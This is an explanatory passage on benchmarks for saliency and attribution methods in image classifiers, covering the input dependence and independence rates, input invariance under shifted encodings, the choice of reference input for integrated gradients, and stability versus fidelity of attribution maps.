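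*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using random networks as a null hypothesis, so that a finding about a trained network counts only if it is stronger than what the same analysis finds in random ones. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper calls this test a low bar and suggests harder comparisons, such as with a network that has one random block or is only partly trained. A partly trained network may already have useful edge and texture filters, so if its map differs from the fully trained network's, that is better evidence that the latter reflects what the network learnt later in training.

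## Comparing a region with and without an added object

Yang and Kim's second score, the input dependence rate (IDR), uses only the scene model and compares two images of the same scene, one with a pasted object and one without. The scene model doesn't need the object, so the region should get less attribution when the object covers it than when the original scenery shows. This is a clearer prediction than randomising a network allows, since randomisation should change the saliency maps but in no predictable direction.

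Let $x^+$ be the image with the object and $x^-$ the image without it. The region attribution $g_c$ is the average score over the object's mask, and the same mask applies to both images. Over a set of $N$ pairs,

$$\mathrm{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x^+,\,x^-)} \mathbb{1}\big[g_c(f_s, x^+) < g_c(f_s, x^-)\big],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Yang and Kim interpret 1 − IDR as a false positive rate, the share of images in which a map would mislead a person into thinking that the object mattered.

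### Five invented pairs

| Pair | Region with the object | Region without it | Lower with the object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | No |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |

The inequality holds for three of the five pairs, so the IDR is 0.6 and the false positive rate is 0.4.

The count ignores the size of each difference. In pair 3 the object is bright in the map, and a viewer would conclude that the network used it, yet the pair counts as a success. In pair 4 the object is practically invisible in the map, yet the pair counts as a false positive. Pair 5 is a tie, which also counts as a failure because the inequality is strict. A method that returned blank maps would therefore have an IDR of 0.

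Ignoring size also has an advantage. The model contrast score is higher for methods whose maps are bright over large areas, but dividing all of a method's region attributions by ten would leave its IDR unchanged. The average difference between the two columns, 0.11 here, would show how much a method's attributions change, but it would depend on their scale. Reporting both the IDR and the average difference would be better than reporting either alone.

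Scaling still matters within a pair, because Yang and Kim rescale each map separately. Suppose a region of scenery has a raw score of 6, the highest in its map, and the object that covers it in the other image has a raw score of 3. If nothing else in the second map scores above 3, the region scores 1.0 in both maps after rescaling, so the pair is a tie even though the raw attribution fell by half, as it should.

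### Why the object should score lower

The earlier version of Yang and Kim's paper bases the expected direction on the idea that an object found in every class should ideally get almost no attribution. It also describes how training could produce this result for the plain gradient, by making the derivatives at the object's pixels small as the network learns from images in which the object doesn't help classification.

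The argument from relative importance is weaker and easier to defend. If the scene model does better once the object is removed, the object must have mattered less to its predictions than the scenery it hid. Accuracy gives little support for this argument. In the earlier version, accuracy was 94.0 per cent with the objects and 93.6 per cent without them. After the removal, roughly 1.6 per cent of all images changed from correctly to incorrectly classified, and 1.2 per cent changed the other way. The scene model was trained only on composites, so images without a pasted object differed slightly from its training data, which may explain the small loss.

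Even a clear gain in average accuracy would say little about any single image, and IDR makes its prediction for every pair. The network's confidence in the correct scene is more useful, because the tester can compare it within each pair. Let $F$ be that confidence, and let $x^g$ be the same image with the region filled in grey. If the contribution of a region is the confidence lost when grey replaces it, then

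$$\underbrace{\big[F(x^-) - F(x^g)\big]}_{\text{scenery}} - \underbrace{\big[F(x^+) - F(x^g)\big]}_{\text{object}} = F(x^-) - F(x^+).$$

The grey image cancels out, so the choice of filling doesn't matter. Under this definition of importance, the object should get less attribution than the scenery exactly when removing the object raises the model's confidence.

Confidence rose in 86.7 or 79.5 per cent of images, depending on which of Yang and Kim's two figures is right. A method that measured these contributions perfectly would therefore have an IDR of about 0.87 or 0.80, not 1. A method with a higher score would be following the expected direction in some images where that direction is wrong.

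Many of the exceptions probably occur when an object, such as a dog, is pasted over empty sky or a blank wall and so hides nothing that identifies the scene. The object and the patch behind it then matter about equally little. A correct method scores both near zero, and either score is about equally likely to be slightly higher. If a fifth of the objects covered such patches, a correct method would lose about ten percentage points.

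The tester could avoid this by using only pairs where the confidence clearly rises, or by checking for each pair whether the attribution and the confidence change in the matching direction. The second option would also use the images in which the object helped.

### Results on the original composites

Yang and Kim ran ten trials of 100 pairs each. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest IDR, and Yang and Kim recommend them where a low false positive rate is critical. They point out that the gradient needs the least computation, since many of the other methods have to compute it as a first step. The gradient ranked much lower on the model contrast score than on IDR. A likely reason is that its maps are sparse, which limits the difference in brightness that the model contrast score measures but not the number of pairs that IDR counts.

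When the region was placed at random, the IDR was about 50 per cent, which Yang and Kim treat as the chance level. For 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error at that level is 1.6 percentage points, so chance variation between images can explain only small differences between methods.

However, a method can score far from 50 per cent without responding to the network. An edge detector would give the object less attribution whenever the object had fewer edges than the scenery behind it, so it would score well if most of the pasted objects were smooth and most of the scenery was leafy. The model contrast score gives such a map exactly zero, but IDR has no similar safeguard. Repeating the count on the object model would provide one, because the object should usually get more attribution than the scenery there.

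TCAV did best in the comparison between models, but it can't be used in this one because it gives no region attribution to compare within a pair. The derivative it computes for each image measures sensitivity to a small step towards "dog", not how much a particular part of the image contributed. The comparison would also need a concept for whatever the dog covers, which could be a corner of a pillow in one image and a curtain in the next.

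### Results with 53 kinds of object

Li and colleagues repeated the test on eBAM, their larger set of composites. They kept the name IDR but reversed the inequality, so their score is the share of images in which the object gets more attribution than the scenery. Lower is better:

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.2% | 12.4% |
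| Grad-CAM | 9.0% | 19.6% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 20.3% | 28.3% |

Subtracting these numbers from 100 per cent gives Yang and Kim's IDR only if there are no ties. A tie counts as a failure in the original definition and as a success in the reversed one. Among the five invented pairs, the reversed score is 0.2, but the original false positive rate is 0.4. A blank map gets the worst possible score under the original definition and the best under the reversed one. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so whole regions of its maps can be exactly zero, which can produce ties. Its original IDR on ResNet50 may therefore be lower than 91 per cent.

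All five methods fail much less often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The plain gradient has by far the lowest failure rate, at about one in 200 images on ResNet50. In an example with an airplane pasted onto an iceberg, the gradient and integrated gradients maps have clear dark spots where the airplane is, while guided backpropagation marks the airplane's edges.

Parts of the discussion in Li and colleagues' paper do not fit these numbers well. It says that Grad-CAM "falls back" on ResNet50, but Grad-CAM comes second of five there and fourth on VGG16. The remark may refer to the gap between Grad-CAM and the gradient method, which is large on both networks, whereas Yang and Kim found the two methods about equally good. The paper's summary also says that advanced methods derived from the gradient obtain a lower IDR. The table shows the opposite, so the summary seems to use the original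 definition of IDR instead.

Grad-CAM's change of rank is hard to explain by resolution. Its grid is finer on VGG16, which helped it when the score was the share of attribution on the object, but its false positive rate is more than twice as high on VGG16 as on ResNet50. Guided backpropagation's rate is lower on VGG16, at 2.7 per cent compared with 20.1 per cent on ResNet50. With hundreds of thousands of images, chance differences between images can't produce gaps this large. But there is only one trained scene model of each architecture, so the gaps may be due to the architectures or to those two particular networks.

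Contrastive excitation backpropagation ranks last on both networks, although it ranked first on both when Li and colleagues compared the object's share of attribution in the two models. These results are compatible because a method can move most of its attribution onto the object when the task requires it and still leave a little on the object in the scene model. If the scenery behind the object gets even less, IDR counts a false positive, however little the object gets. The average size of the differences in those image pairs would show whether a person could see them.

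The gradient's IDR of 99.5 per cent may be too high. If removing the object raised confidence in 80 to 87 per cent of eBAM images, as it did in Yang and Kim's images, then the gradient would give the object too little attribution in at least one image in eight. Li and colleagues report no confidence figures, so the share of eBAM images in which removal raises confidence could be higher. But the gradient is not meant to measure what a region contributes, and a network can be insensitive to small changes in a dog even when the presence of the whole dog affects its output.

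The gradient gave the same kind of object about five times as much attribution in the object model, so its low scores are not an artefact of how the objects look.

### Objects that count against the scene

Removing a dog can raise the model's confidence in "bedroom" because the dog hid a useful pillow, or because the dog itself was evidence against a bedroom. In the second case, the correct score for the dog is negative. Yang and Kim discard negative scores on the grounds that their test is about false positives.

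Suppose that the dog's true contribution is −0.3 and that it covers a blank wall with a contribution of 0. A method that reports both numbers correctly can get three different results:

| Treatment of negative scores | Dog | Wall | Result under IDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | −0.3 | 0 | Success |
| Set them to zero | 0 | 0 | Tie, counted as a failure |
| Take absolute values | 0.3 | 0 | Failure |

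Setting negative scores to zero also makes a dog that lowers the network's confidence look the same as an irrelevant one. If the wall had a small positive score, the pair would count as a success even though the map would show zero for the dog.

How to treat negative scores depends on the method, because they do not always mean evidence against the class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that a negative derivative means that dimming the pixel would raise the class score. Discarding the negative values of a gradient map therefore removes pixels that the network may be just as sensitive to as those that remain. *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks* (2019) points out that in class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, negative values can instead mark objects whose presence counts against the target.

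*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tried all three treatments for each method, and absolute values worked best for integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM. However, absolute values hide whether a feature counts for or against the class. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) leaves the absolute gradient out of its comparison for this reason, and reports that the assumption of no negative evidence did not hold on its tasks. Calculating IDR with each treatment would show how much the ranking of methods depends on the treatment.

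The same object can also contribute positively in one picture and negatively in another. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) examines regions of natural photographs whose contribution changes sign with the context, for a ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, a transformer. It compares Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of other regions, with scores based on the least core, another solution from cooperative game theory. Shapley values gave these regions more credit than the least core did in 82.5 per cent of cases on the ResNet and 80.6 per cent on the transformer. For randomly chosen control regions, the least core gave more credit on average. Two principled methods can therefore disagree systematically about the kind of region that IDR tests. In addition, when a dog's influence depends on the background, no single expected direction can be right for every image.

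### Leaving out the wrong answers

Yang and Kim calculate IDR, like the model contrast score, only on correctly classified images. This filter removes some of the images in which the object mattered most. For example, if adding a dog changes a correct "bedroom" prediction to a wrong one, the dog was important, but the filter excludes the composite. If the image without the object must be classified correctly too, the filter also removes cases in which the network relied on the object to recognize the scene. Those cases contradict the expected direction, so excluding them makes the test's assumption more accurate.

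By the accuracy figures above, the two groups together make up just under 3 per cent of the images, so the filter can't change an IDR by much. Its larger effect is to limit which images the result applies to. People often turn to a saliency map because a classifier has made a mistake, and an IDR from correct answers alone gives no information about the maps for misclassified images. Li and colleagues define their version over the entire dataset, which avoids this gap but lets the classifier's errors affect the score again.

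## Changing the input while the output stays the same

In the scene model, a pasted dog should lower the attribution of the region it covers, but other changes to an image should leave the attributions the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) argue in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that a saliency map should not change when the input is transformed in a way that doesn't affect the model's prediction. They call this input invariance and test it by adding the same fixed pattern to every image. Yang and Kim's third score, the input independence rate (IIR), works on one image at a time, using a patch designed to leave the network's output nearly unchanged.

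### A shift that the first layer cancels

Suppose that a network $f_1$ classifies images $x$, and that we want a second network $f_2$ to classify the same images after someone has added a fixed pattern $m$ to each of them. The second network needs no training. A neuron in the first layer of $f_1$ computes $w^\top x + b_1$ before its ReLU. We copy the whole network and change only the biases of that layer, to

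$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m.$$

Given a shifted image, the neuron in the copy computes

$$w^\top (x + m) + b_2 = w^\top x + w^\top m + b_1 - w^\top m = w^\top x + b_1,$$

which is the value it had before. All later layers therefore receive the same values too, so $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every image. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ shows that the gradients are also equal. The two networks are one classifier with two different zero points, like a temperature in Celsius and in kelvin.

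Unlike in the earlier comparisons, the equality is exact and holds for every image. But it requires each first-layer neuron to have its own bias, as in a fully connected network. A convolutional layer uses one bias per filter at every position, so it can compensate for a uniform shift, except near borders padded with zeros, but not for a pattern that varies across the image. Testing a ResNet with such a pattern would require an extra layer in front that subtracts the pattern.

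### Handwritten digits in two encodings

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second network received the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the pixel values ran from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3 per cent accurate, as the derivation requires.

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet each gave identical maps for the two networks. PatternNet estimates from the data what input pattern drives each neuron. All three methods use only the weights, the estimated patterns and which neurons are active, and the shift changes none of these.

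Gradient times input failed this test. For example, two pixels might both have a derivative of 0.5, one in the black background and one in a white stroke of the digit. In the first encoding, their values are 0 and 1, so their scores are 0 and 0.5. In the second, their values are −1 and 0, so their scores are −0.5 and 0. The map now shows the background instead of the white strokes.

Layer-wise relevance propagation failed for a similar reason, because it divides relevance in proportion to $x_i w_{ij}$, which also depends on where zero lies. A relative of it called PatternAttribution passed. It replaces the input in that product with a direction $a$ estimated from the data. For a linear neuron with output $y$,

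$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{w^\top \mathrm{cov}[x, y]},$$

and adding a constant to every $x$ doesn't change a covariance. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

### Moving the reference input

Integrated gradients measures contributions from a reference input $x'$. If the reference shifts along with the images, the distance from it stays the same:

$$(x_i + m_i) - (x'_i + m_i) = x_i - x'_i.$$

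Each point on the line from $x' + m$ to $x + m$ is a point on the original line shifted by $m$, and the second network has the same gradient there as the first network has at the unshifted point. The two maps are therefore identical for any pattern $m$.

The rule for choosing the reference determines whether it shifts with the input. An all-zero reference does not shift, so it is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second. The two maps are therefore computed against different images, and their scores have different totals, $f_1(x) - f_1(\text{black})$ in the first case and $f_1(x) - f_1(\text{white})$ in the second. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a uniform reference filled with the darkest pixel value in the dataset. This value shifts with the images from 0 to −1, and integrated gradients passed the test with this reference.

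The darkest-pixel rule fails when the shift is checkered. Suppose the shift adds 0.5 to every second square of a grid and nothing to the others. The darkest value in the dataset is still 0, so the reference is still uniformly black. A background pixel in a raised square is now 0.5 above the reference and can receive attribution, so the checkered pattern appears in the map.

Kindermans and colleagues then designed a shift that would put a picture of their choice into the map. To make gradient times input produce a desired map $\hat{s}$ for an image $\hat{x}$, they solved for the shift pixel by pixel:

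$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f_1 / \partial x} - \hat{x}.$$

Multiplying the gradient by $\hat{x} + m$ then gives exactly $\hat{s}$. Where the derivative is small, the shift has to be large. A desired score of 0.1 at a black pixel takes a shift of 0.2 if the derivative is 0.5, but a shift of 2 if it is 0.05. They therefore limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3, which kept the digit visible. The picture was a hand-drawn cat, and it appeared in the maps of several methods besides the one the formula was written for:

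| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered shift | Cat-shaped shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, darkest-pixel reference | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same | Same |

The cat is in every image that the second network receives, so it is a common feature with a commonality of 1.0. If someone removed the cat from one image, the network's biases would still subtract it, and the output could change. A map that highlights the cat may therefore be correct as a comparison with a black image, which has no cat, even though it looks like a false positive. That comparison does not help someone who wants to know what distinguishes one digit from another, because all the digit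 images contain the cat.

On this reading, the experiment shows that a carelessly chosen reference gives a misleading attribution map. It is weaker evidence against integrated gradients itself than against gradient times input, where zero acts as a reference that the user never chose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists sensitivity to irrelevant input transformations among the reasons to doubt attribution methods, without distinguishing these cases.

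### What to measure from

Kindermans and colleagues left open how to choose a reference. They point out that normalising the data, for example by subtracting the average image, would undo a constant shift but not other transformations. Later authors mostly treat the reference as part of the question an attribution answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit reference as a possible advantage because it makes that question clear, but warns that an average weather or climate state may never occur in reality.

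In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) compare a reference to the road against which a car's speed is measured. An object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a black image, so a map measured from black explains only how the output differs from those. Cui and Fan nevertheless recommend black because, they argue, people and models both read image content from pixel values whose natural zero is 0. The MNIST experiment is a counterexample, since zero means white in the second encoding.

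For classifiers of tissue slides, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from slides without tumours as the baseline for a tumour slide. The resulting map shows what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, which is closer to what a pathologist wants to know. The paper rejects several of the usual baselines. A vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning because the classifier's inputs are numerical summaries of small tissue patches, and the dataset average tends to resemble the more common class.

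*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) shows how much the choice matters by comparing methods on 500 ImageNet photographs. The scores below come from DiffID, a test that inserts and deletes pixels, and higher is better. The second and third methods follow different paths from the reference to the image.

| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
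| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Ordinary integrated gradients scores nearly twice as high with a blurred reference, which also puts it ahead of the guided version. Its benchmark results, including those in Yang and Kim's tests, therefore depend on both the method and the particular reference used.

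*FRInGe* (2026) describes another option, Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many references sampled from the data. This average would pass the constant-shift test even with the cat, because every sampled reference would contain the cat too.

### A dog patch that the network seems to ignore

The constant shift needs a specially altered network, but Yang and Kim's IIR works with any image and any trained network whose gradients are available. They used the network trained on scenes without pasted objects. For each scene $x$, they looked for a patch $\delta$ that still looks like a dog but leaves the scores of all classes nearly unchanged, so that $f(x + \delta) \approx f(x)$.

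Yang and Kim cite *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which found that networks can be far too insensitive to meaningful changes in their input, so it is plausible that such a patch exists. The number of colour values in the patch is another reason to expect this. A square patch a third as wide as a 128-pixel image has about 5,500 colour values, while this network has only ten class scores. Thousands of independent small adjustments to the patch therefore leave all ten scores the same, at least to a first approximation.

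Yang and Kim find the patch by gradient descent on the loss

$$L = \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 - \eta_1 \|\delta\|_2 + \eta_2\big[(x+\delta-p_h)^+ + (p_l-x-\delta)^+\big] + \eta_3 \sum \delta \odot (J - I_c).$$

The first term is the change in the output. The second rewards a large patch, since $\delta = 0$ would otherwise be a perfect solution. The third penalises pixels above the highest valid value $p_h$ or below the lowest, $p_l$. The last is meant to discourage changes outside the patch's region. Here $I_c$ is the region's mask and $J$ is a matrix of ones. As printed, this term sums signed values, so darkening the surroundings would lower the loss. The intended version presumably uses absolute values.

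The search starts from a picture of a dog and stays within a small distance of it, so the result still looks like a dog. In Yang and Kim's example, the change in the vector of class scores had a length of 0.2, while the vector itself had a length of 31.9. A classifier's decision depends on the gaps between scores rather than their overall size, so the ratio of 0.6 per cent is not very informative. But the change also has little effect on those gaps. It can move the log-odds of a class by at most 0.28, so a class with a probability of 95 per cent would keep at least 93 per cent.

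Comparing class scores is also better than comparing probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves all probabilities unchanged but can change the gradients of the scores arbitrarily. Equal probabilities are therefore no reason to expect equal attribution maps from a method that explains a class score.

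The IIR is the share of images in which the region's attribution changes by less than a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}|}{a_i^{-}} < t\right].$$

For each of the $N$ correctly classified scenes, $a_i^{+}$ is the region attribution with the patch, and $a_i^{-}$ is the region attribution of the same pixels without it. Yang and Kim set $t$ to 10 per cent.

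### Most methods highlight the patch

Yang and Kim ran ten trials of 100 image pairs. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best. Most of the other methods gave the patch much higher attribution than the scenery in over 80 per cent of images. In the example maps, the dog stands out clearly for integrated gradients (with and without SmoothGrad), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

Yang and Kim suggest that methods using the pixel values directly, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients, respond to the patch because it is so visible in the image. They therefore question the common practice of multiplying an attribution map by the image before showing it. Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, and they link its failure to its known tendency to mark edges.

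Yang and Kim chose the 10 per cent threshold by looking at maps and judging that a larger change was clearly visible "in some methods". They acknowledge that the right value depends on the viewers and the application. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection gives researchers additional choices that can reinforce their biases. As a partial check, Yang and Kim also average the relative changes over 100 images without applying a threshold. This gives roughly the same ranking, so the ranking probably doesn't depend much on the threshold.

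Both versions divide by the region's original attribution, so they overstate small changes when the original is close to zero. A region that goes from 0.010 to 0.012 has changed by 20 per cent and fails, though nobody could see the difference. A region that goes from 0.50 to 0.54 has changed by only 8 per cent and passes. This affects sparse maps more than smooth ones because sparse maps have many regions near zero. It makes the plain gradient's good result more impressive and may exaggerate the failures of some other methods. A threshold on the absolute change in brightness would be closer to what a viewer sees.

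The score also doesn't penalise maps that never change. A uniformly grey map would have an IIR of 100 per cent, and an entirely blank one would make the formula divide zero by zero.

### Evidence that cancels out

A deeper problem is that an unchanged output doesn't imply that the network ignored the patch. Take the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and the input $(1, 1)$, and add the patch $(+2, -2)$:

| | Without the patch | With the patch |
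|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Average of the positive scores, gradient times input | 1 | 1.5 |

The patch leaves the output at 2, but the model hasn't ignored it. The first feature now contributes 3 and the second −1. Gradient times input reports exactly this, and in a linear model nobody disputes that these are the contributions. Setting the negative score to zero, as Yang and Kim do, the region's average rises by half, so a correct attribution fails the test. (If we also rescale each map so that its highest score is 1, the average falls from 1 to 0.5 instead, which is a failure too.)

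The plain gradient passes only because the gradient of a linear model is the same for every input. It would have passed with any other patch, even one that changed the output a lot.

Much of the failure comes from discarding negative scores. The signed average of gradient times input is 1 in both columns. In any linear model, the signed total over the region changes by exactly as much as the output, so it stays the same when the output does. For integrated gradients in a deep network, completeness fixes the signed total over the whole image, though attribution can move between the patch and its surroundings. Computing the IIR with signed scores would show how many of the reported failures remain.

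Cancellation of this kind can also occur without invented patches. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes two measurements, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is a signal and $d$ is a disturbance that affects both. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. Raising $d$ from 0 to 5 with $s = 1$ changes the input from $(1, 0)$ to $(6, 5)$ and leaves the output at 1. The model still uses $x_2$, because without it the output would be 6.

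Gjølbye and colleagues call $x_2$ a suppressor variable and regard attribution to it as a false positive, since it has no statistical relation to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) takes the same view and notes that for linear models, gradient-based methods reduce to the weights, here $(1, -1)$, which give both measurements equal importance. The objection is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the data, but an explanation of what the model computes should give $x_2$ some attribution. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise allows that a watermark may get a high score because it helps a model suppress unwanted variation. The IIR is meant to test explanations of what the model computes, so it can't treat every such attribution as a mistake.

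Yang and Kim's search procedure makes cancellation likely. It starts from a dog, which would probably change the class scores, and adjusts the pixels until the total change is close to zero. The loss doesn't favour a patch the network doesn't respond to over one whose effects cancel. Yang and Kim describe the search as moving the input perpendicular to the gradient. The patch in the example also moves the input this way, since $(1, 1) \cdot (2, -2) = 0$, and each of its two parts has a large effect.

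They add that the gradient stays fixed because the model is fixed, so they expect little change in attribution. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, but in a deep network, a patch as large as a dog can switch many ReLUs on or off and so change the gradient, even if the class scores don't change.

A tester could look for cancellation by adding only part of the patch. In the linear example, adding only the $+2$ raises the output to 4, and adding only the $-2$ lowers it to 0. If many random parts of a dog patch each left the class scores unchanged, that would be good evidence that the network ignores the patch and that a method highlighting it is wrong. Yang and Kim report no such check.

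Grad-CAM's success may also be partly due to how it is computed on a ResNet50. The model averages its last feature maps over all positions, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. If Grad-CAM uses those feature maps, the cells of its map, before the final ReLU, add up to the class score minus a constant. A patch that leaves the score unchanged must therefore leave this total unchanged. This doesn't guarantee the result, because attribution could still shift from other regions to the patch's own, but other methods have no comparable advantage.

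Unlike in the other BAM comparisons, the test images are also unlike the network's training images, which contained no pasted dogs, let alone dogs that an optimiser had adjusted to cancel their own effect. A method might therefore work well on ordinary images and fail on these, or the reverse.

### Invisible changes

Yang and Kim wanted a patch that people would notice. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) instead looked for barely visible changes to the input that keep the output about the same but turn the saliency map into a chosen picture. In one case, the picture showed the text "this explanation was manipulated".

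*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains how this can happen in a ReLU network. The output is continuous and piecewise linear, so it changes little over a short distance. The gradient is constant on each piece but jumps where pieces meet, so a tiny step across a boundary can change it a lot. The gradient map is accurate on both sides of the boundary, so any fault lies in the shape of the network's function or in the choice to explain a prediction by its slope at a single point.

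These attacks also limit what can be concluded from the plain gradient's good IIR. Yang and Kim optimised the patch only to preserve the output, not to disturb the map. An attacker who optimised for both goals could make the same method fail.

### Transformations that should move the map

If a photograph moves ten pixels to the right and the classifier doesn't care, the saliency map should move ten pixels too. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, extend the idea of input invariance to such cases. For a set $G$ of transformations $g$ that leave the model's output unchanged, they measure

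$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\; g\,e(x)\big],$$

where $e(x)$ is the saliency map and $s$ is the cosine similarity. The score is 1 if transforming the image first and computing the map afterwards always gives the same result as the reverse order.

The reference input matters here too, and it must undergo the same transformation as the image. Methods that used a random reference scored lower even on exactly invariant networks, because the reference did not move with the image. A black reference works for translations, since they leave a black image unchanged, but it was the wrong choice for the cat-shaped shift of Kindermans and colleagues.

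Most real classifiers are only approximately invariant, and Crabbé and van der Schaar found that this makes a large difference. One network trained on randomly translated images was almost invariant, yet its saliency maps no longer moved properly with the image. A small change in a function's value can come with a large change in its slope. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its derivative by as much as 10. The outputs compared in the IIR are also close but not equal, so even a perfectly correct gradient map can change.

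### Stable maps and faithful maps

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also define similar inputs by the model's output. For each test image, they train a small image generator to produce variants that look like the original and whose score for the predicted class stays within a set distance of the original score. They then average the distance between the saliency maps. This measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks, for example at accuracies of 84 and 57 per cent on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Kiourti and colleagues take this as a sign that their measure reflects the methods and not the quality of the network.

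The constant order may also be an artifact of the definition, which sets no common scale for the maps, so a method that produces larger numbers will look less stable on any network. The criterion for similar outputs is also loose. The examples allow the class score to differ by 5, and a fall of that size, with the other scores unchanged, divides the odds of the class by about 150. Some change in the map would then be appropriate.

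They also measured fidelity, or how well the summed attribution scores of random sets of pixels predict the drop in class score when those pixels are replaced. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were among the less stable methods but had higher fidelity. Replacing pixels has the usual faults of removal tests, and on MNIST the replacement was black, which favours methods that use black as their baseline. Still, we would expect this result if some methods are stable because they respond too little to the input.

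The Explanation Reliability Index of Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, covers more kinds of change, including small noise, duplicated features, retraining and gradual shifts in the data. For each kind, they average the distance $\Delta$ between the original explanation and the one after the change, and convert it to

$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}.$$

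An explanation that never changes has $\Delta = 0$ and a perfect index of 1, whatever the model does. Sengupta and colleagues rightly present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness. In their results, measures of the overall statistical dependence between a feature and the output were more reliable than integrated gradients or Shapley-based methods. Some of these dependence measures describe a whole dataset rather than explain each input separately, so a small change to one input could hardly make them unstable.

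*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses the requirement to train the classifier. When the attribution map fails to follow a rotated or shifted image, training adjusts the classifier until it relies on corresponding evidence in both versions. This may well produce a better classifier. But once a network has been trained to give consistent maps under some attribution method, their consistency is no longer independent evidence that the method is correct.

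A test can also keep both the input and the output fixed and change only how the network stores its computation. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) does this with transformers, whose attention heads compare words or image patches by multiplying two weight matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves every output unchanged, but it halves the first matrix's gradient and doubles the second's. In one language classifier, such rescaling changed 4 of the 22 heads that a gradient-based ranking selected for removal as unimportant. After removal, one version of the classifier had an accuracy of 95 per cent and the other 51 per cent. Rescaling does not change gradients with respect to the input, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

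## Making sure the model uses the intended feature

A pasted object can test an attribution method only if we know how much the network relies on the object. Even if the object predicts the label perfectly, the network might not use it when something else in the picture predicts the label equally well.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for correlated features. If two features are interchangeable and a network relies on the first, swapping its two input connections gives an equally accurate network that relies on the second. A random training procedure that treats both features alike will sometimes produce one network and sometimes the other. The theorem doesn't cover procedures that favor one feature, and image classifiers do favor some features, such as texture. But a tester rarely knows in advance whether a network will rely on the dog or the bamboo.

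### Dogs in bamboo and birds in the sky

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in their dataset against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. They trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, then tested it on backgrounds without animals. It was 97 per cent accurate, so they concluded that it had learnt to use the background. They compared saliency maps with a mask that assigned all the importance to the background.

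Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on this dataset could be highly accurate on the backgrounds alone and also on the animals alone. The 97 per cent accuracy therefore shows that the network didn't need the animal, but the network may still have used it. A map that marked both the animal and the background could be correct, but scoring it against the mask would count any attribution to the animal as an error.

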